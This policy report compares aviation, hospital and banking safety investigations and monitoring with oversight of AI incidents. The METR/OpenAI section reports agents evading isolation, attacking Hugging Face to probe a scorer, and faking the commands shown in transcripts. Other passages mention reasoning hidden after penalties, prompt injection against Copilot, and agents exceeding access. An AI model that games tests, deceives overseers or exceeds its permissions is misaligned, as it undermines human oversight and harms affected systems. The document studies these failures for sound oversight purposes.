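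In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because regulators may themselves contribute to accidents, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, hold hearings, take depositions and inspect wreckage and test records, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

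The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, so it uses outside experts. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency can make an airline, a manufacturer or a union a "party" to the investigation. The parties supply technical staff, but not lawyers. They check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose their own findings, which the NTSB publishes. They take no part in analysing the evidence or writing the final report. The board's five members vote on the probable cause, according to NTSB (2024).

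The party system depends on companies being honest. Boeing was a party to the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded in 1996, and said it had no studies on whether vapour in the central fuel tank could ignite, but it had withheld one on the military version of the aircraft. The NTSB then commissioned a review, RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, which recommended strengthening the party process and describing causes more broadly. The NTSB has fewer than 100 investigators and still relies on parties. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions the independence of its investigations because they rely on outside help.

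The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but its staff keep in contact with the recipients and track what they do, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. By 2014 it had issued about 14,000 recommendations, and the recipients had adopted 73% of them in whole or in part, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *National Transportation Safety Board* article on exl.pages.dev.

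Annex 13 investigations aim only to prevent accidents. Courts and regulators can still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires separate proceedings for that. In the EU, the information that investigators collect after major accidents may be used only for safety, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which proposes similar investigations for robots. American law lets lawyers suing for damages use the NTSB investigators' factual reports, which can include flight data, but not the final report, which gives the board's opinion of why the aircraft crashed.

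### The Boeing 737 MAX: from a recorder to a new law

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later. Two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air had disagreed by about 20 degrees. An automatic system, MCAS, had then pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS so that the 737 MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS used only one of the two sensors at a time, and the pilots' manual did not explain the system.

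Indonesia's investigators published the basic facts within 30 days, and the FAA had already ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals. In December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. The Indonesian investigators had found the danger quickly, but regulators held the power to ground the aircraft.

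Investigators also asked how the FAA came to approve MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a failure and correct it within seconds. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making MCAS push the nose down, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause it to do so. The test pilots therefore never faced the several alarms that a faulty sensor set off in the Lion Air cockpit. Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA, which had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently.

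Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors instead of a single cause. They included the design of MCAS, a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and incomplete records of the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight. Each factor involved a different organisation that could have prevented the accident.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a high angle, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator. A law passed the following month requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gives the agency more control over company employees who do approval work. Prosecutors dealt with blame separately, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiring to defraud the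 FAA.

Annex 13 did not settle every dispute. Ethiopia's final report came out in December 2022, long after the 12-month target. The NTSB complained that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance and linked only to an outdated version of the American comments. The NTSB published its own comments, so readers could at least compare the two accounts.

### Hospitals that investigate themselves

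After a serious error, a hospital typically carries out a root-cause analysis. A small team interviews staff, builds a timeline and keeps asking why each step happened. If a nurse injects concentrated potassium chloride instead of saline and the patient dies, the team might find that the two ampoules looked alike, that the pharmacy had recently changed supplier, and that the ward kept both on one shelf.

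The team's recommendation depends on how far it traces the causes. If it stops at "the nurse did not read the label", it will probably recommend retraining, which does little to prevent another tired nurse from making the same mistake. If it goes further, it may recommend removing concentrated potassium from the ward, which makes the error much harder to repeat. But the team usually answers to the managers who set staffing levels and budgets, and may hesitate to name those as causes. The team also examines one event in one hospital, so another hospital may keep the same two ampoules side by side. England's health service began replacing its root-cause framework in 2022 and now lets hospitals investigate fewer events in more depth, with more attention to working conditions.

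England also created a national investigator in 2017, and its first head had run Britain's air accident investigations. Since October 2023 this body, now the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), has had legal powers to enter premises, demand documents and question people. It does not assign blame, and the law generally protects what staff tell it from disclosure. Organisations must reply to its recommendations but don't have to follow them. HSSIB looks for risks that affect many hospitals and investigates only a few subjects at a time, so hospitals still investigate most deaths themselves.

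HSSIB may lose its independence. In July 2025 a review for the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. An investigator inside the regulator would find it harder to ask whether the regulator had missed something. Congress removed the same conflict from American aviation in 1974.

### What METR found at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August 2026. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings of its own investigation.

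METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

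The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much broader set. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model.

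OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. The agents worked out how to generate the codes that were supposed to prove success, but believed that the automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

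The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent had secretly run a different command from the one shown. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. By 19 July, agents had gained control of the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered them much. Air accident investigators may have to work with a damaged flight recorder, but they do not have to check whether the aircraft altered the data.

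Another weakness was that METR had AI agents read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR found no case of its AI analysts lying but was not confident that it would have caught one. METR also never learned why a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

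### METR's powers beside the NTSB's

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The NTSB, by law | METR and OpenAI, by agreement |
| Scope | Whatever may have contributed to the accident | Seven agreed questions, within dates OpenAI chose |
| Documents and data | Can issue subpoenas | Could ask OpenAI for more |
| Witnesses | Can take sworn testimony | Spoke to nine researchers with OpenAI's cooperation |
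| Physical evidence or the model | Can inspect wreckage | Could not run the main model |
| Company's influence on the report | Checks facts and submits proposed findings in public | Could remove non-public information; commented on structure, emphasis and tone |
| Result | Probable cause and recommendations | Preliminary answers to the seven questions |
| Follow-up | Tracks each recommendation | OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |

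OpenAI seems to have used its power over the text sparingly. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The deeper problem is that METR needs companies to invite it back. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with them and that worry about deterring future invitations influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation, so a manufacturer it criticises can't stop it from investigating the next crash.

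METR was much faster, however, publishing four weeks after reaching the agreement, whereas the NTSB generally aims for 12 to 24 months. A developer may replace the model several times during an investigation that long. An AI investigator could follow Annex 13 by publishing the basic facts within 30 days and taking longer over the causes.

### Who investigates under the AI Act

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under EU law, providers must investigate serious incidents themselves, and that nothing specifically requires the provider of an AI system to report the result. Developers who have signed the Code of Practice must give the authorities a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such an analysis resembles a hospital's analysis of its own error and has the same weakness if the cause is a management decision.

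The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel can only raise concerns. It can't compel access or require action on its own. The AI Office can demand information and impose fines, which makes it more like the FAA than the NTSB. A developer facing a fine has good reason to answer through its lawyers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that public incident databases have no investigators, so they can't take on the NTSB's role either.

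According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, Chatzipanagiotis argues for applying aviation's principles to the AI Act by separating incident reports from liability and having independent investigators examine incidents. The EU would then need a second body alongside the AI Office, because an office that punishes developers can't easily promise to use their candid answers only for safety.

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the EU and the American states:

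1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

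The third would remove the need for an invitation. Lawmakers would still have to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate, and a small agency could not examine every escape from a sandbox. Like HSSIB, it could choose the cases other developers could learn the most from. It could also borrow the party system, in which engineers from OpenAI and Hugging Face would supply facts but not write the conclusions.

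An aircraft carries a registration number on its tail, but an AI agent can create an account under any name, so the victim of a break-in may see only an unknown intruder. The public learned whose agents had breached Hugging Face only when OpenAI identified them. If OpenAI had not looked or had kept quiet, an investigator might not have known which company to ask for records.

The fifth recommendation concerns evidence that developers may destroy unintentionally. After an incident, engineers want to fix the model at once, just as railway operators want to clear the track. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the AI Act bars providers of high-risk systems from changing a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before they inform the authorities. A developer could preserve the evidence and still repair the model by saving a copy first. In *Incident Analysis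 for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that companies keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators also need proof of which version was running, but the Act does not yet define how to provide it, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

The last recommendation would bring AI closer to aviation, where the NTSB tracks whether its advice is followed. For example, an investigator might recommend isolating agents from one another, and six months later a regulator could ask whether each developer had done so.

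### Can anyone establish why a model did it?

Engineers can take a broken fuel pump apart, but they can rarely identify the part of a neural network that produced a bad decision. Even the developer may not know the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

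Investigators can still find causes that people can fix. Ezell and colleagues look for these causes in the system's training and design, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's errors of understanding or judgement. In the Hugging Face breach, the circumstances included impossible tasks and a package store that let agents see each other's activity. The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks and isolate the store without knowing which weights led an agent to join the attack.

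Even after those repairs, the model might behave just as badly in another setting. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate may have contributed to the behavior, but METR's terms did not let it investigate this. An investigator with the NTSB's freedom could have asked for the training records.

An agent's written reasoning can help investigators, as a cockpit recording does, but it may leave out some of what influenced the agent. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide that reasoning. Investigators should therefore check the reasoning against the agent's actions.

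Investigators also cannot replay several days in which 1,200 agents reacted to each other and expect the same result. Air accident investigators can't replay a crash either, so they reconstruct it from recordings and test one link in the chain of causes at a time. An AI investigator could give a preserved model an impossible task and access to a message board 100 times, then repeat the test with a solvable task. If the model tried to cheat 60 times in the first test and 5 times in the second, the task's impossibility would very probably be part of the explanation. METR could not do this with the main model, so a duty to preserve evidence should cover both the logs and a copy of the model that investigators can run securely.

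Trade secrets limit what investigators can publish. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the unreleased model. In aviation, the NTSB hears cockpit voice recordings, but American law protects some of them from publication. An AI investigator could likewise see everything and publish only part of it, provided that the law, rather than the company, determined what to withhold. The investigator could share the method for faking commands only with other developers, who need to defend against it.

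Countries would also have to agree on which of them leads an investigation. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the victim was Australian, but an American company held the model and its records. Under a rule like Annex 13's, Australia would lead, and the United States would supply information and could send a representative. Without such an agreement, Australian investigators must rely on cooperation from OpenAI or the American authorities.

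## Records made automatically: flight data, transactions and AI logs

Pilots, nurses and companies can report only what they notice. Flight recorders, payment systems and AI servers also record events that people miss or choose not to report. Airlines and banks have searched such records for decades, and both have found it easier to collect the data than to identify the events that matter and act on them.

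### How airlines monitor ordinary flights

An airliner's recorder stores measurements such as speed, height and rate of descent throughout every flight. Investigators use them after a crash, and many airlines also download them after uneventful flights. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains how to run a voluntary US programme of this kind.

Suppose an airline decides that its aircraft should descend no faster than 1,000 feet per minute shortly before landing. Software checks every flight and flags those that exceed the limit, including ones the pilots may not have thought worth reporting. A single fast descent may be due to a gust of wind. But if 40 of 500 landings at one airport exceed the limit, compared with 5 of 500 elsewhere, something about that airport's approach is probably the cause. The airline can then change its training or ask air traffic control to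 start descents earlier.

Few pilots would welcome having their mistakes recorded, so airlines restrict who can see which crew was flying. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that only a "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, can see the date, flight number and other identifying details. NBAA's *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program*, a guide for business aviation, advises against giving this role to a manager who can fire or discipline people. The gatekeeper may also interview the crew, who might explain, for example, that an air traffic controller kept them high until the last moment. DOT, the US transport department, describes a rule that stops the FAA from using data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, participating airlines must send the FAA aggregate data.

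Airlines also pool their data through a programme called ASIAS, which grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A contractor removes identifying details and combines the data, so an airline can compare its record with everyone else's. But PSA Airlines told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear.

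### The warnings in Washington's flight data

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Analysts then searched existing data from October 2021 to December 2024 for earlier close encounters near the airport, which nobody had routinely counted before. They found 15,214 occasions, about 390 a month, when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

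The total is less alarming than it sounds, because only about 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period involved such an encounter. Many were probably legal, since pilots who can see each other may agree to pass closer than usual, though radar doesn't show whether they had. Only 85 encounters, about two a month, were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The count depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and Price (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that close encounters had no standard definition. Without one, it was hard to tell whether Washington was more dangerous than other busy airports.

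The airport looked safer than average by a more familiar measure. Airliners carry a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Reagan National it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system does not give these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, because it would raise too many false alarms near the ground. The helicopter route crossed the landing path at 200 feet or less, so the count left out the most dangerous encounters.

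An automated FAA tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The NTSB found that reviewers mostly considered whether someone had broken a rule, but a helicopter could follow every rule on that route and still pass about 75 feet below a landing jet.

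More data might not have prevented the collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the route, but the FAA didn't adopt the proposal. It also refused to mark "hotspots" on helicopter charts, partly because it used that word only for places on the ground. The NTSB's probable cause includes both the failure to review available data and the failure to act on recommendations.

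Some operators that could have changed how they flew never saw the data. PSA had no access to the radar analyses. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high. About half of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch that included the collision site exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Another helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off collision warnings. The NTSB has since recommended a standard definition of a close encounter, a public database of them, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one.

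The FAA removed the most dangerous stretch of the route from its charts in March 2025. But Skores (2026) reported in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* that aircraft were still getting too close together. In *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, Ryan (2026) described a November report that calls for stronger safety oversight at the airport.

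### How banks look for dirty money

Banks have to find criminals among their customers, most of whom are honest. A bank first checks each customer's passport or entry in a company register, finds out who really owns a business, and asks what the account is for. It uses this information to work out what activity to expect. If a bakery that normally deposits a few thousand dollars a week receives $400,000 from abroad and sends it on the same day, the bank's software raises an alert.

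An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as the sale of the bakery's building. If the payment still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses these reports and passes useful information to the police. US banks normally have 30 days to file and are not allowed to tell the customer, who could otherwise move the money or destroy evidence. The unit can also connect reports from different banks, for example if three banks each see only one odd payment to the same company.

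Most alerts are false because criminal payments are so rare. Suppose that 1 transaction in 10,000 is criminal, and that the software flags 90% of criminal transactions and 1% of legitimate ones. A million transactions would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

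Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are true, or 0.9%. If the software caught all 100 criminal transactions, that share would rise only to about 1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of legitimate transactions, while still catching 90 criminal ones, would raise it to about 8%.

A second check helps more. Suppose an analyst reviews the 10,089 alerts, recognises 90% of the criminal transactions and wrongly suspects 1% of the legitimate ones. That would leave 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 45% would be true. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 crimes, instead of the 10 missed by the software alone. The gain would also be smaller if the same innocent features misled both the software and the analyst.

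Banks have a reason to send doubtful reports anyway. Suppose a report costs the bank $200 in staff time, while failing to report a crime costs it $100,000 in fines on average. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance of a crime is above 0.2%. The average alert in the table has a 0.9% chance, so reporting every alert would cost the bank less than ignoring them all. The financial intelligence unit would then receive 10,089 reports and have to find the 90 useful ones itself.

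The economist Előd Takáts modelled this behaviour formally in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) and found that American evidence was consistent with his model. In the model, higher fines can make reports less informative, and Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. Such evidence can't show that any particular report was defensive, since outsiders don't know what the bank suspected. A report that looks useless today may help the police years later, when another bank reports the same customer.

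### What AI logs can contain

An AI host can record much more about an event than a bank can about a payment. Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help an investigator explain what an AI agent did. The table groups the main ones and adds what each may leave out.

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and how the model answered | What the user did with the answer |
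| Hidden instructions and outside material | Whether the application provider's instructions, a web page or an email misled the model | Material that never passed through the host |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote while working on the task | Other influences on its answer |
| Tool calls and results | Which files an agent opened, or which purchases it tried to make | Later effects on someone else's computer |
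| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and who gave it access | Whether the user understood the risk |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test again | Changes to software outside the host's control |
| Account and session identifiers | Which events belong together | Who was really using the account |

In 2025, security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public notices did not explain why the assistant had followed the instructions. A log of only the final output would show the leak but not its cause. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the output, the reasoning text and a history of changes to the assistant's defences.

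Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety documents of 11 developers. Seven explicitly described monitoring users and six described monitoring outputs, but only Microsoft and NVIDIA described ways to trace outputs or usage further downstream. The companies may do more in practice than they disclose.

Even complete logs don't help a victim who can't tell which company holds them. Aviation has a similar problem. Analysts who examined a set of 366 collision warnings near Reagan National Airport could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123.

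An agent identifier is a code that an agent presents whenever it contacts another system. If an agent damaged a website, the website's owner could use the code to ask the agent's host for the matching logs. The code could point to a session without naming the user. The host should attach it automatically, because an agent that had already ignored its instructions might also leave out the code. An agent running on a private machine would carry a reliable identifier only if its owner cooperated.

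### How long to keep the logs, and who may read them

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a fixed initial period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage where the risk is higher, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things from a user's account, or reads material about weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

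Keeping logs for only 30 days may be too short for harm that nobody notices at once. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Under a 30-day limit, those logs would have been deleted by then. Extending the period once an investigation starts can't bring back deleted records. A host could keep the model version, permissions and times of tool calls for a year, and delete the text of conversations sooner. Investigators would know that an agent had contacted the police, but perhaps not why.

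Storing records for longer also increases the risk to privacy. A conversation with a chatbot may describe an illness, where a bank record would show only a payment to a clinic. Removing names only partly protects people because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. They recommend processing as little sensitive data as possible and documenting where it goes, but acknowledge that keeping less data can make an incident harder to trace.

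False alarms add to the privacy problem. If a service answered 100 million prompts a day and its monitor performed like the bank's software, the monitor would flag 9,000 harmful prompts and about a million harmless ones. At five minutes per alert, the company would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading conversations they had no reason to see.

Developers reduce the work of review by checking in stages. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen prompts and outputs as they arrive, slower and more thorough classifiers that examine what was flagged, and periodic reviews of combined logs. People then read only what remains. A company could also use a gatekeeper, as airlines do. A reviewer would see the flagged passage without the account name, and the gatekeeper, someone outside the enforcement team, would release the name only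 if the passage suggested serious harm. This would work less well when the text itself reveals who wrote it.

### What automated monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

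The monitors worked best on problems that were simple to count. One raised an alarm if more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. But a request still counts as completed when the model answers with nonsense, so this kind of monitor misses the problem. Invalid output, including poor answers and faulty content filters, was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents, and users often had to report it. In some cases, faulty chips made a model produce gibberish.

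Some of the gap may be temporary. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The data also can't show what share of harmful conversations a monitor would miss in 2026, because they are nearly three years old, come from one company and mostly concern service faults, not misuse.

In AI services, 11.0% of the monitors' alerts were false, compared with 3.8% in other services and over 99% in the bank example. Outages are much easier to recognise than crimes, because failed requests pile up quickly and look different from successful ones. Monitoring ordinary conversation for dangerous intentions is more like the bank's task.

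Engineers took longer to resolve reports from people than automated alerts, and had to pass more of them to a different team (14.3% compared with 9.3%). One reason is that an automated alert often includes the name of the failing service and a link to a repair guide, while a customer may know only that the answers have become strange.

### Is transaction monitoring the closest model for AI?

Banks and AI hosts both process huge numbers of transactions or requests for customers they barely know, and both look for rare misuse. Ansari describes a proposal to make cloud companies identify customers who train advanced AI models, much as banks identify account holders. Extending this requirement to everyday use of AI models would be harder. Training a large model takes a long time and is done by a large, identifiable customer, while everyday use consists of a great many small requests, many sent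 by other programs.

Transaction monitoring is probably the closest existing model for deliberate misuse by customers, but flight data monitoring is a better guide when the AI system itself goes wrong. If a company's agent enters a network that its operator had closed to it, the event resembles an aircraft exceeding a preset limit, and the company can look for similar cases among its other agents. The lesson from Washington, that a flag achieves little if nobody acts on it, also applies to AI. OpenAI's staff had an automated alert in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, and let the test continue.

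Activity spread across several providers is also easier to trace in banking than in AI. A transfer between banks leaves a record at both, and the financial intelligence unit can combine their reports. When someone switches AI services, the new provider cannot see the earlier conversations, and no central unit connects the two sets of records. Creating such a unit would give a government office access to very private text, so it would need a narrow list of reportable dangers and strict limits on access.

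Models that people run on their own machines are a bigger gap. Banks have a similar problem with cash, which they can't follow from hand to hand. But criminals who want to spend large sums usually have to bring the cash into the banking system eventually, and a bank may notice it then. The output of a self-hosted model may never pass through an AI company. Ansari found that 15 of 20 ways to monitor or control AI use already have a technical basis in commercial services, assuming a cooperative host and users of low to medium capability. None of the 20 was adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

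Banking has no equivalent of a model's reasoning text. A payment record shows what the bank did with the money, whereas reasoning text is the model's own account of its work and may not match the process that produced the answer. A mail server's record of a sent message is better evidence than an agent's statement that it sent one, especially since METR found transcripts in which agents had hidden the commands they really ran.

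If lawmakers required AI companies to report suspicious use, they would also have to avoid giving those companies the same incentive banks have to report everything. A large fine for each missed case would encourage companies to forward doubtful conversations in bulk, which would intrude on privacy more than bulk reports of payments do. Lawmakers could instead penalise a company for failing to run a reasonable monitoring system, and require checks on samples of both the cases it reported and those it dismissed.

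## Counts of use and studies that link use to harm

An AI company can use its logs to count how often people use a model and how often it fails, and regulators need both numbers. Suppose one model draws 100 reports in a million uses and another draws 200 in ten million. The rates are 100 and 20 reports per million uses, so the model with fewer reports has five times the rate. Abraham and colleagues warn that counts of AI incidents depend on the scale of use, delays in reporting and media attention as well as the true rate of harm.

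Dividing by use corrects only for scale, so differences in how readily people report can still distort the comparison, as they do between hospitals.

### The units that older industries use

Airlines count both flights and flight hours, and which count is used can change which airline looks safer. Suppose Airline A makes 100,000 one-hour flights and has 10 hard landings, while Airline B makes 10,000 ten-hour flights and has 2. Both fly 100,000 hours, so A has five times as many hard landings per hour, but B has twice as many per flight. Flights are the better unit here because every flight has one landing, however long it lasts. For engine failures at cruising altitude, hours would make more sense.

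Drug regulators often start by counting prescriptions, which pharmacies and insurers already record. But a week of antibiotics and three months of blood pressure tablets each count as one prescription, and some patients never take what they are prescribed. Patient-years account for the length of treatment, but 100 patient-years can mean 100 people treated for a year or 1,200 people treated for a month. A harm that takes ten months to develop could appear only in the first group.

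Hospitals divide the number of falls and infections by bed-days, the total days patients spend in hospital. Suppose a hospital has 50 falls in 10,000 bed-days, or 5 per 1,000. It then starts sending healthier patients home sooner, which removes 2,000 bed-days and 2 falls. The rate rises to 6 per 1,000, although the hospital is no more dangerous for anyone in it.

Banks can divide the number of fraudulent transactions by the total number of transactions, but this counts a £3 coffee and a £3 million transfer equally. Dividing the money lost to fraud by the money moved accounts for the size of each transaction, but a few large payments can then hide thousands of small frauds.

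### Which unit would suit AI?

AI companies could count users, conversations, tokens, hours of agent activity or completed tasks. A count of users is the easiest to explain, but some people use a product much more than others. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If the risk per message stayed the same, the daily risk per user would rise by half over those six months.

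Counting messages creates a similar problem when agents do the work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people wrote blog posts in its chat products and in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median chat conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. If the same share of posts were defamatory in both, a rate per prompt would make the agent look about 13 times as bad.

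Token counts measure computing work better than danger, because even a short answer can contain a wrong dose. In the same data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

Hours of work are a suitable measure of use for an agent that could stray into a closed network at any moment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But a faster model does more in an hour, so its hourly error rate could rise even as its work became more reliable.

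A task is probably the closest equivalent of a flight, since it has a beginning, an end and a result. However, there is no agreed rule for where one task ends and the next begins. Sessions are easier to count, but one may contain several tasks.

The best unit depends on where the opportunity for harm lies:

| Harm | Suitable unit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Conversations that seek medical advice | Someone has to classify the conversations |
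| Worsening mental health | Users followed over months, with time spent | People may use several accounts or services |
| An agent deletes files or enters a closed network | Tasks or hours in which the agent had the necessary access | Tasks and agents' speeds vary |
| Biased ranking of job applicants | Applications ranked | Perhaps only the application provider knows the number |

A regulator should set the unit for counting use, because a developer could choose one that makes its rate of harm look lower. If agents delete 10 databases in a million tasks of 2 million tokens each, the rate is 10 per million tasks, or 5 per trillion tokens. The second figure sounds better, and it would fall further if the model used more tokens per task with the same number of deletions.

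### Vioxx and the trouble with common harms

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in the United States in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, US doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions for it. Case reports were a poor way to detect the risk. Many people who took Vioxx were older and had arthritis, and some of them would have had heart attacks anyway, so a doctor treating one of them for a heart attack had no particular reason to blame the painkiller.

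The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial that tested whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed them for a median of nine months. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with Vioxx. But 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The article that reported the trial in 2000 left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out, because it had no placebo group.

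A later trial, APPROVe, randomly assigned 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps to Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events in 3,059 patient-years, compared with 26 on placebo in 3,327. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a difference of about 7 extra events a year for every 1,000 people who took the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx after seeing these results.

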